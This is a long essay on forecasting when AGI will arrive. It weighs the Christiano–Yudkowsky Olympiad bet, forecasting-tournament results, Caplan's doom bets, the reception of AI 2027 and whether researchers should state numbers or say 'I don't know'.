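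Even this may overstate what the result shows about their wider views. Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, the weight given to Yudkowsky's views relative to Christiano's should double. He later withdrew that recommendation because neither of them had thought carefully about the Olympiad. One reader suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead.

Under this rule, forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. If Yudkowsky thinks the chance is 16%, he can expect a score of −0.63 by saying so, compared with −0.68 if he said 8% and −0.71 if he said 30%. But one event rarely gives much evidence about which of two forecasts this close is better. Even if 16% was exactly right, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only about 0.05 bits on Christiano, so he would need about 20 independent bets like this one to expect a lead of one bit.

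The words "very unlikely" would have hidden the disagreement, since they cover 5–20% on the 2015 intelligence scale. A forecast of 64% would have earned Yudkowsky more credit, beating Christiano's by eight to one, but it would have lost him 1.35 bits if no AI had won gold. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky state a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit for winning. Some others were bolder, including one reader who gave 30% and a trader who reported pushing the price on a play-money market about the question down from 58% to 40%.

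Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests, usually taking the sixth problem to be the hardest. He was more confident about this forecast than about the one on gold medals, because a contestant can win gold without solving every problem. In 2025, OpenAI's model solved the first five problems but not the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no probability for an AI solving the hardest problem, so he and Christiano can't be compared on this question, even though it was closer to what Christiano believed.

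The bet also tested little of their larger disagreement. They had failed to agree on a bet about economic growth or the general pace of AI, partly because Yudkowsky could hardly win some of those bets unless the world ended. After the Olympiad result, one reader admitted losing track of which views of the future the bet was supposed to distinguish.

### What the tournament forecasters expected

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast the same Olympiad event and the scores that language models would reach on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and the understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened.

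| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Olympiad result favors Yudkowsky's 16% over the superforecasters' forecast by seven to one and over the experts' by less than two to one. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities would favor the experts by about 65 to one. But rapid progress in language models drove all four results, so the evidence is much weaker than that. An observer could reasonably conclude that the experts had better expectations about language models without concluding that they were better forecasters in general.

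On the 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated climate technology. The median superforecaster expected companies to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

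Their forecasts of training costs were badly wrong in the other direction. Asked how much the computation for the most expensive AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, the median superforecaster said $35 million and the median expert $60 million, as Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, reports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-4.5 model in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 specialised chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Even the lowest of these figures give a substantial cost:

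40,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours × $1.50 ≈ $130 million

This is almost four times the superforecasters' median. The highest figures give about $1.2 billion. Cotra had forecast $1 billion by 2025, though in 2022 she came to think this less likely. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI had spent $490 million training Grok 4, released in July 2025.

The participants had written down their reasons, so readers can now see which argument failed as well as which number was wrong. Some who gave low figures argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years and that technology companies were cutting budgets. Others followed Cotra in expecting companies to spend much more as AI became more valuable.

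The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100. This doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasts about AGI, because nobody knows yet which of those forecasts are right. But scores on short-term forecasts have not yet helped anyone decide which side to believe about existential risk.

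### Plans and corrections

Many plans depend on the whole distribution of dates. Suppose a funder accepts the invented researcher's forecast for AGI: 25% by the end of 2028, 50% by 2033 and 75% by 2045. The funder is choosing between a three-year project and a ten-year one, both starting in January 2027 and both worthless if AGI arrives before they finish. If the chances are spread evenly within each period, the short project has a 70% chance of finishing in time and the long one about 44%. The long project is the better choice only if its results would be more than 1.6 times as valuable as the short one's. A funder who hears only "probably not before the 2030s" can't make this comparison.

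The funder may need only a rough range, though. If the long project would be five times as valuable, it is the better choice as long as its chance of finishing in time is above 14%. Two advisers who put that chance at 30% and 60% would then recommend the same project. An exact number matters most when the options are close in expected value.

This argument rests on arithmetic, not on evidence that planners do better when they receive numbers. The Bay of Pigs is only suggestive. The report's author later believed his vague wording had helped cause a disaster, but no one can know whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had read "30%". A plan can also go wrong because the number was wrong, as it would have for anyone who budgeted using the superforecasters' estimate of training costs.

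The claim about correction has a good example in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Before the outcome was known, Christiano wrote down how a gold medal would change his mind. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. These figures also determine what he should have concluded from a failure. His 25% has to equal the average of his two possible later views, weighted by how likely he thought each outcome was:

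0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x, so x ≈ 0.24

If no AI had won gold, he should have lowered his forecast by about one percentage point. Readers could have objected if he had lowered it by ten points after a failure or left it unchanged after a success. If he had said only "This would be a big surprise," he would have committed himself to much less.

Part of this benefit comes from defining an event and a deadline, which doesn't require a probability. The panellist who was only "quite confident" about Winograd schemas could still be proved wrong. A probability also lets us measure how wrong a forecaster was. It protects the forecaster to some extent too, because someone who gave 16% to an event that then happened can fairly say that such events happen about one time in six.

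### When a number is not enough

Some people want forecasters to bet on their beliefs, not just state a number. In Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that he used to think people who bet were fools, but now thinks people who don't bet are "knaves" and that intellectuals who won't put money on their beliefs are frauds. A reader replied that someone can be confident in a belief and still hate losing money.

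Drafting a bet can clarify a disagreement. Caplan has a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on whether AI will transform the world economy by the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan first describes what the two men believe in ordinary language, then dismisses that description as "vague poetry". The literal terms include a fourfold rise in world output. They also leave Caplan to judge whether Karnofsky's conditions have plausibly been met, so Karnofsky has to trust his opponent.

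In January 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI that doesn't share human values will end the world by 1 January 2030. A pessimist who wins such a bet can't collect, so Caplan, the optimist, paid Yudkowsky $100 straight away (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface at the deadline.

What the bet implies about Yudkowsky's beliefs depends on the interest rate. Suppose he could otherwise borrow at a yearly rate r, after inflation. Borrowing $100 elsewhere would cost him 100(1 + r)¹³ by 2030, while Caplan's money costs him $200 if the world survives. If p is the chance of doom, and any loan goes unpaid when the world ends, he should simply take whichever loan is cheaper, and p doesn't matter. The usual calculation instead asks what the $100 would be worth if he kept and invested it. He breaks even when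 the value of that investment equals his expected repayment:

100(1 + r)¹³ = 200(1 − p), so p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

At a zero real interest rate, anyone who accepts the bet for profit must think the chance of doom is at least 50%. The longer the loan lasts, the more the interest matters. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet at the same odds, in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500 in 2030. That bet has less than four years to run.

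| Real interest rate | Lowest chance of doom that makes the 2017 bet worthwhile | The same for the 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | at least 44% |
| 5% | 6% | at least 39% |

At a real interest rate of about 5.5%, the 2017 figure falls to zero. Even if Yudkowsky was certain the world would survive, he could then invest the $100 and repay Caplan in 2030 without losing money. Caplan therefore described his side mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the arrangement differed from any other loan, apart from the publicity. The 2026 bet is a stronger sign of pessimism, because without any chance of doom an investor would need a real return of about 19% a year or more to break even.

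Even the 27% figure depends on the assumption that Yudkowsky was trying to make money. He wrote under the announcement that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". Yudkowsky had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars, while Caplan had won all of his own, so Yudkowsky jokingly proposed using Caplan's winning streak to save the world. Inferring a forecast from a bet is therefore risky without asking why the person made the bet.

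A perfect betting record can mislead as well, because bettors choose which offers to accept. One reader of Caplan suggested that his real skill was in finding people willing to make bad bets. A researcher who has to accept offers from anyone faces the opposite problem, adverse selection. Suppose a researcher gives a benchmark result a 30% chance, and an employee of an AI company offers to bet heavily against it at odds that imply 20%. The odds look attractive, but the employee may have seen the test results. A sensible researcher might refuse the bet or lower the forecast, even if the original 30% was honest.

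Because the pessimist is paid first, the optimist also bears the risk of not being repaid. Yudkowsky might be unable to pay in 2030, or either side might forget. If Caplan thought there was a 20% chance of losing his money for such reasons, his expected return would fall from 5.5% to about 3.7% a year, even if he was certain that the world would survive. This hardly matters for $100. For a large sum, the optimist would want security, but if the pessimist has to set money aside until 2030, they can't spend it before the catastrophe they expect. Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. But lenders can limit how much they borrow, and someone who gives doom a 30% chance still has, by their own estimate, a 70% chance of being left with the debt.

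## What harm can a stated number do?

Stating a number can do harm even if the forecaster turns down every bet. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long reply to the biological anchors report, Yudkowsky (2021) called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared that the probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions" if he relied on them. He also worried about how thinking about timelines affects people's mental health.

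### When the intuition is better than the number

After years in the field, a researcher may sense that a 30-year research plan is a bad idea without knowing whether AGI has a 55% or an 85% chance of arriving in that time. If a colleague presses for a number and the researcher says 60%, both may start calculating with it. The calculation will leave out most of what the intuition was based on, and its result may support a plan that the researcher would otherwise have rejected at once.

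The first number a person gives can be unreliable. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the AI Futures Project's regular revisions, placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. When he looked at his numbers more carefully, he found he was close to Lifland on both main milestones, and he admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". His first answer was worse than his considered one, as Yudkowsky would expect, but writing it down gave him something to check.

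Lifland once trusted his intuition over an explicit calculation. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a system somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder. Lifland suspected the model had undiscovered flaws, so he chose a median of 2030. In the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, he wrote that 2030 now looked like the better answer. Three months later, the whole group expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, to arrive in 2027, which would mean the model's date was closer than his.

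Yudkowsky worried about relying on a stated probability, but a forecaster can state one without relying on it much, as Lifland did with the model's date. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a reason not to use numbers carelessly or demand one immediately from somebody who normally reasons without them. It doesn't show that people who have worked on a forecast for months should keep it to themselves.

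### Fear

Yudkowsky wrote that, in his experience, AGI timelines were "not great for one's mental health", and that other people seemed to have weaker "immune systems" than he did. In the 2025 essay *Consider chilling out in 2028*, the LessWrong writer Valentine raised a related concern about the emotional effect of dates that always seem to be just ahead. He proposed that people reconsider their fears in 2028 if nothing terrible has happened by then.

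One reader objected that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so 2028 would be too early to test about 80% of the recorded predictions. Someone replied that this was news, because almost everyone seemed to be worrying about the next few years. In this case, explicit forecasts were less frightening than the general impression. Another forum commenter pointed out that timeline models sometimes give later dates than people hear at AI companies and house parties in the San Francisco Bay Area.

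Numbers can also make a terrible claim sound trivial. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Wennerberg (2026) complains in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that Hubinger reported this "as if it were a fun little factoid".

All of this evidence is anecdotal, and nobody in these exchanges measured whether a date distresses people more than a vague warning does. The objection applies even to careful forecasts of a near date, because a well-argued 25% chance of AGI within two years is at least as frightening as a careless one. But most of the fear probably comes from believing that AGI is near, and people can pass that belief on without numbers. Researchers who find the subject distressing still have a good reason to decline to answer.

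### Precision that the evidence can't support

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that if keeping track of all the considerations is too vexing, one can always make up a number. A commenter on the *AI 2027* forecasts made this complaint more carefully, arguing that intuitions are only as reliable as the process that produces them. People who forecast AGI get very little feedback on whether they are right, and informed people still disagree, so there is little reason to think anyone's intuitions are accurate to within a few years or percentage points.

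The critic wanted forecasters to give a set of probability distributions instead of a single wide one. Suppose a forecaster has a median of 2040 and thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2070. This forecaster is very uncertain, but has still picked one exact distribution out of many similar ones. The critic would ask why the median is 2040 instead of 2045. If the forecaster has no good reason to prefer either, the critic would advise keeping both, along with everything in between. Philosophers call such a set an imprecise probability. The critic still thought some medians were unreasonable, such as 2060, because AI was progressing too fast.

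Imprecision matters when a decision depends on which distribution one picks. For example, it could matter to a student who should start a five-year doctorate only if there is at least a 60% chance that AGI won't arrive before the degree ends.

| What the evidence supports | What a forecaster says | What the student should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 65–85% | 75% | Start, because every figure in the range is above 60% |
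| 45–75% | 62% | The evidence doesn't settle the question, though "62%" makes it look settled |

One of *AI 2027*'s authors agreed that nobody could determine the model's inputs precisely and expected people to keep disagreeing about them. He still thought the work was valuable because it gave people a new framework for thinking about the question and showed the authors' reasoning more openly than words alone could. The critic replied that a range of forecasts would show it more openly still. Another commenter defended medians by arguing that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unprecedented events. But that record only shows that forecasters can be precise up to a point, in some fields. Friedman and colleagues, for example, measured precision on questions that closed within months.

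The critic is right about what the evidence supports, but the student still has to decide. Starting the doctorate means acting as if the chance is at least 60%, and turning it down means acting as if it is lower. An exact number can help the student choose, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

Exact numbers also attract useful criticism, because they give critics something to correct, which a claim that AGI might come "fairly soon" does not. A writer known as titotal published a long critique of the code and mathematics behind the *AI 2027* timelines. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, replied that the way to get criticism this good is to publish the wrong answer at length and then listen. The *AI 2027* forecasters dropped one of their arguments and admitted that a graph they had shared on Twitter was not typical of the model's results. In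 July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

Forecasters can reduce false precision by adjusting a model's output or by using several models. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, thought their model was too confident about when the Automated Coder would arrive. He lowered the probability of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's new estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Readers can learn more about the uncertainty from this spread of more than a year than from one model's distribution. The spread may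 still be too narrow, because the methods rely heavily on the same evidence about Anthropic, and the speed-up in that evidence was very unlikely under the group's August model.

Governments may need a stricter standard than individuals, so a forecast that is good enough for choosing a career may not be good enough for passing a law. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science with a court, which excludes rumours even though a rumour can be good evidence. Scientific rules like this are slow, but they let people with different starting beliefs agree. Cotra is therefore more sympathetic than most equally worried people to the argument that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, although she strongly disagrees with its proponents about the risks themselves.

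Exact forecasts can be falsely precise, but a forecaster can avoid this and still be explicit by giving a range. "Between 30% and 60% by 2035" is a numerical forecast, and it rules out many other estimates.

### What happened to *AI 2027*

Even if a forecaster states the uncertainty carefully, listeners may remember only the date. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would affect the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Their scenario, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, was one guess at how this might happen. They called such forecasting "an impossible task" and wrote two endings. They were specific because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and wanted people to be able to check years later who had been right.

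In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague claim is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if that story is unlikely. Each added detail can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true, yet readers tend to find a detailed story more likely because it is easier to imagine.

The title made the date even more prominent. Yudkowsky (2025) wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he had shaken his head when he saw the title. He thought the authors were giving up their credibility in 2027 by "pretending to be a prophet", in return for short-term gains at the expense of more cooperative people. He added that he had been telling people for years to stop trading timelines as if they were astrological signs.

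One of the authors was surprised, because the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before publication. They had chosen it partly by surveying themselves. Other options included "What 2027 Looks Like", "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Kokotajlo liked the first because it echoed "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post of his that had held up fairly well. Discussions with others had also convinced him that the title should be short and contain "27". In hindsight, one author thought that only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. But a commenter pointed out that only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence would be like, and that it is mostly about when powerful AI will arrive.

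Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended publishing the date. He argued that people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, so that others have a chance to act and they themselves can "stand corrected when it doesn't happen". Another commenter thought the authors' timelines were too aggressive but told them not to worry about the title. The commenter argued that few people would hold the year against them if AI had advanced dramatically by the end of 2027, and that calling it "AI 2029" would not have helped if it hadn't.

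Habryka's argument is a good reason for people to publish what they believe, but the title didn't quite do that. 2027 was the authors' mode, and their medians were later. By their own forecasts, AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027, so they should have expected the title to look wrong. In return they got attention, with almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks. Whether that was worthwhile depends partly on how many of those visitors understood that 2027 was the mode.

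In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed mistakes in articles by the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others. Some articles implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates any delay. They also attributed the default dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, though these were based on Lifland's assumptions. The project accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently.

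The correction didn't reach everyone. In October, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January, a delay of seven years. His median was actually 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and in January it was December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. He then moved his forecast earlier again in April, so even the correct January figure was out of date by October.

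The table shows how his and Lifland's AGI forecasts have changed. AGI here means the project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The April 2026 dates are approximate because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says both medians moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
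| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The forecasts moved later for most of a year after publication and then moved earlier. Lifland's median moved by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, and sceptics can reasonably say that such large changes show how little anyone knew. But forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and these two have left a record of when they did and, in most cases, why. The November revision may be an overreaction. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with that position and warned that people were updating too quickly.

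The scenario's detail has at least allowed its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which later data raised to about 75%. By August they put it at 70–90%. Their largest error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get. They also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened. In November they estimated that the speed-up from AI's help with research was five months ahead of the scenario.

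Yudkowsky's prediction about credibility can't be tested until 2027 is over. So far, forecasters who expected slow progress have more errors to explain. Todd found that company leaders were almost the only group to have been too optimistic over 18 months, and only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well. But the public may judge the authors by the title alone, however good their other predictions were.

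Warnings can turn into deadlines even when the speaker is careful. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told *WIRED* that AI's own developers think it "could kill us all" this decade. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) worries about what happens when people repeat such a warning as a date and drop the "could". He points out that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 doesn't establish that someone will deploy them, that safeguards will fail or that everyone will die by then, and that each of those claims needs its own argument.

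Adding more qualifications may not solve the problem. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, responded to the November update by giving perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would stop people living normally within a year, through death, enslavement or events such as a major war. Wennerberg thought that Shlegeris and the report had buried this alarming claim under "dry qualifiers". A forecaster can fail to convey either the danger or the uncertainty. The sensible response is to put the qualification next to the date, for example by giving the probability for 2027 in the title or first sentence instead of in a footnote. That would answer most of the complaint about *AI 2027*, though a newspaper could still leave the probability out of its headline.

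### Telling competitors that AGI is near

Some people have kept short timelines secret because they feared what others would do if they believed them. One participant in Yudkowsky's discussion of Open Philanthropy recalled a 2018 talk hosted by about two people who worked closely with the organisation or whom it treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important enough to get involved in but not that it was very dangerous.

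This is one person's memory of a private event, and nobody else can check it without knowing who was there. The fear is plausible, though. A company that hears "AGI could arrive in ten years and might kill everyone" may act on the forecast and ignore the warning. Critics say *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, encouraged an arms race in this way.

A reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* suggested that people publish hashes of beliefs they can't reveal. A hash is a short code computed from a text. In practice, nobody can work out the text from the code, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches. A forecaster could use one to prove in 2030 what they believed in 2026. This makes the forecaster more accountable without alerting competitors, but it doesn't help anyone who has to plan in the meantime. A dishonest forecaster could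 also publish hashes of ten forecasts and reveal only the most accurate one, so the method works only if people know how many hashes the forecaster has published.

LessWrong users argued in 2021 about whether to keep AI timelines secret, after a writer recalled that others had discouraged them from estimating in a blog post when AI would arrive. One commenter thought that discussion of short timelines had encouraged research on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve with more computing power and data, and that this research had helped persuade OpenAI to build much larger models. The commenter still thought that open discussion did more good than harm, though not by so much that the opposite view was crazy.

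Another commenter argued that a competitor would learn very little from "timelines are short", but might learn what to build from "timelines are short because the path to AGI is such-and-such", especially if the path is obscure or the author offers new evidence for it. As a small example, a third commenter said they had realised in about 2014 that a song can be represented as an image, so researchers could apply image software to music. They kept quiet, and the first similar paper they knew of appeared in 2018. They couldn't say whether a blog post would have made it appear sooner.

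This distinction protects most plain forecasts, but it creates a problem for people who defend numbers. The reply to the complaint about false precision was that a quantitative model lets others inspect the reasoning. If the reasoning is what helps competitors, the safest forecast to publish is also the one readers can learn least from. The conflict is usually small, because a forecaster can explain that spending on computing power is rising or that AI is speeding up programmers without revealing how to build anything. It becomes serious for people who know a company's unpublished methods.

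The argument for keeping the date itself secret has become much weaker. *Timeline of AI safety* traces the "arms race" among AI companies to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when competitors could see what the technology did. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A company that has ignored all three is unlikely to join the race because one more researcher says "2030". A speech by a senior politician, or by a famous scientist who claims that a focused national project could build AGI now, might still have an effect. In 2018 the objection applied to almost any prominent forecast of a near date, but today it applies mainly to unpublished technical reasons for a forecast and to a few very influential speakers.

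### Time spent on the wrong question

The last objection applies even if every published forecast is accurate. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, argued on the EA Forum that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close. The leader thinks people should choose work that is useful across a wide range of dates, and that anyone who has to change plans after every new forecast has chosen badly. The leader also suggested that people enjoy discussing timelines because it feels like a game with a right answer.

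It also describes people who mistakenly abandon projects that would peak in 2029 because they think everything has to be finished by their median date, then spend months looking for a faster project that turns out to be worse. They ignore both what the first project would achieve before AGI and the substantial chance that AGI will arrive later than the median.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A quick project produces two units of useful work in 2027, two in 2028 and nothing afterwards. A slow project produces nothing in 2027, one unit in 2028 and three a year from 2029 to 2031. Each year's work counts only if AGI has not arrived by the end of that year, so

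expected value = Σ (work in a year × chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of it)

| Forecast | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031 | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median at the end of 2033 | 87.5%, 75%, 70%, 65%, 60% | 3.25 | 6.60 |
| Median at the end of 2028 | 75%, 50%, 40%, 32%, 26% | 2.50 | 3.44 |
| 90% chance by the end of 2028 | 50%, 10%, 8%, 7%, 6% | 1.20 | 0.73 |

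Moving the median five years earlier, to a date before the slow project is fully under way, doesn't change the right choice. Someone who treated the median as a deadline would have switched and lost about a quarter of the expected value. But a sufficiently extreme forecast does change the choice, so timelines matter to some people. The funder's ten-year project described earlier, which is worthless until it is finished, is more sensitive to dates than this example.

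A commenter who disagreed with the PauseAI leader accepted that people plan too much around a median year, but argued that researchers don't yet know everything they need to, and that narrower estimates of when the most important decisions will come would help them. The commenter added that forecasts based on evidence had persuaded people outside the field, including some in governments, to pay attention to AGI. The PauseAI leader doubted that dates persuade people well, saying they cause panic and tempt listeners to quibble about the forecast instead of facing the evidence of danger. Neither offered data on how audiences react.

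Technical researchers have made a similar complaint. A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley, summarised their view of timelines as "nobody knows". They thought technical researchers needed to know little more than that AGI "could be soon", and that discussing dates often polarised people and wasted time. They also said a later median forecast might make little difference to which technical research is worth funding, because people usually want to prepare for early arrival, the case in which they have more influence over what happens. But the researcher accepted that some decisions depend on dates, and that people making those decisions should use the best information they have, even if it is poor.

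The two sides can reach the same recommendation, as they did on a pause. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that if the Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause or slow development. The PauseAI leader had recommended a pause without that forecast. For people who already support a pause, the new date changes little except how quickly they try to get one. But someone who had thought there were 20 years to prepare might change their mind about whether to support it.

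The objection that numbers crowd out other questions is about how much time the field gives to dates, since publishing a number doesn't oblige anyone to neglect those questions. The AI Futures Project itself wrote in its January correction that how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman is at least as important to forecast as when AGI arrives, and gets far less attention. The correction was still mostly about arrival dates, because newspapers had written about those.

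## Is "I don't know" an acceptable answer?

A researcher who worries about these harms can decline to give a date, usually by saying "I don't know". Whether this is acceptable depends on what the researcher means, because the words can describe very different states of mind.

| What the speaker has | A fuller version of the reply |
|---|---|
| No belief | "I have never thought about it." |
| A very wide distribution | "10% by 2030, 50% by 2060, and it could take centuries." |
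| A set of probabilities, none of them preferred | "Between 10% and 60% by 2035, and I can't narrow it down." |
| A belief they won't disclose | "I have a number, but I'd rather not share it." |

### What the speaker might mean

Having no belief at all about a subject is rarer than it sounds. Davis, Nesov and PeerInfinity point out in a short wiki entry, *I Don't Know*, that people have to know something about a subject to ask a question about it. Someone who has never thought about AGI would still be more surprised if it arrived tomorrow than if it arrived this century. But people can easily lack a belief about a precisely defined event. For example, few have considered when AI will meet the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition of AGI. "I haven't thought about it" is a good answer from anyone who hasn't, at least until they have had time to think.

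A very wide probability distribution is still a belief that the speaker could state. One reader of Cotra's forecasts wrote in 2022 that it would be "genuinely weird" if AGI were much more than 70 years away, but not particularly weird if it were one, ten or 60 years away. Recent history gives people some reason to be this uncertain. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five within a five-year period.

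When an interviewer asked Yudkowsky about timescales, he said he had no logical way of knowing and was reluctant to make something up. A LessWrong reader accused him of hypocrisy, because he had written a post criticising people who say "I don't know". Another reader replied that the post was about refusing to assign any probability distribution, whereas Yudkowsky was refusing to give one narrower than his evidence justified. The second reader also recalled, without being sure of the year, that Yudkowsky divided his planning effort about equally between a singularity before 2040 and one after it.

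A wide distribution isn't necessarily neutral, though. Suppose two people say they have no idea when AGI will arrive, except that it will take between one and 100 years. One spreads the probability evenly over the years, which gives about a 10% chance of AGI within ten years. The other thinks AGI is as likely to take one to ten years as ten to 100, which gives a 50% chance. Both could claim to be assuming nothing, but they would plan very differently.

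Listeners can also mistake uncertainty for reassurance. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander describes a "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which people reason that because nobody can be sure of a forecast, everything will be fine. A very wide distribution puts less probability on the next few years than a confident forecast of 2028, but more than a confident forecast of 2070. Someone who had been relying on the later date should therefore become more worried when they hear that nobody knows.

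In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI recalls asking someone at Open Philanthropy for their opinion on something. The person declined to answer because they didn't want the people they funded to adapt their own views to it. The researcher found this frustrating, but from a reply like this the listener at least learns that a belief exists, which "I don't know" would have hidden.

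An organisation can also disclose part of what it believes. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that its researchers had no consensus on timelines, but that together they gave a "medium-to-high" probability that AGI would still not exist by, for example, 2035. It added that on average they thought AGI before then was somewhat more likely than they had a year or two earlier, but it did not quantify the change.

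### Does acting commit a person to a number?

Bayesians hold that a rational person's uncertain beliefs can be represented as probabilities, which the person revises as evidence comes in. Many of them think "I don't know" can't be a final answer, because people have to act. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in the 1920s that someone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. Davis and colleagues apply the same idea to people who refuse to choose, arguing that doing nothing is also a choice and so amounts to taking a bet at some odds.

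Suppose the head of a research group can buy an emergency plan that costs one unit and saves 20 units if AGI arrives by 2030. If p is the probability of arrival by then, the plan is worth buying when

20p > 1, so p > 5%

The head may sincerely say "I don't know", but the group will still either have the plan or not. If the head buys it, a Bayesian can infer a probability of at least 5%. If the head then turns down a second plan that costs eight units and would also save 20, the probability should be no more than 40%. With enough choices like these, the Bayesian could narrow the range to a single number.

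Defenders of imprecise probabilities answer that the later choices needn't reveal a number the person already had in mind. Someone whose evidence supports anything from 5% to 60% has good reason to buy the first plan. They may accept or refuse the second, because some probabilities in that range favour it and others don't. Choosing one option doesn't give them any new evidence about AGI.

If the second plan costs 7.9 units instead of eight, a person with a single probability of exactly 40%, who was indifferent at eight, should now buy it. Someone whose probabilities run from 5% to 60% will probably still be undecided. Defenders of "I don't know" see this indecision as a sign that the person has no single underlying probability.

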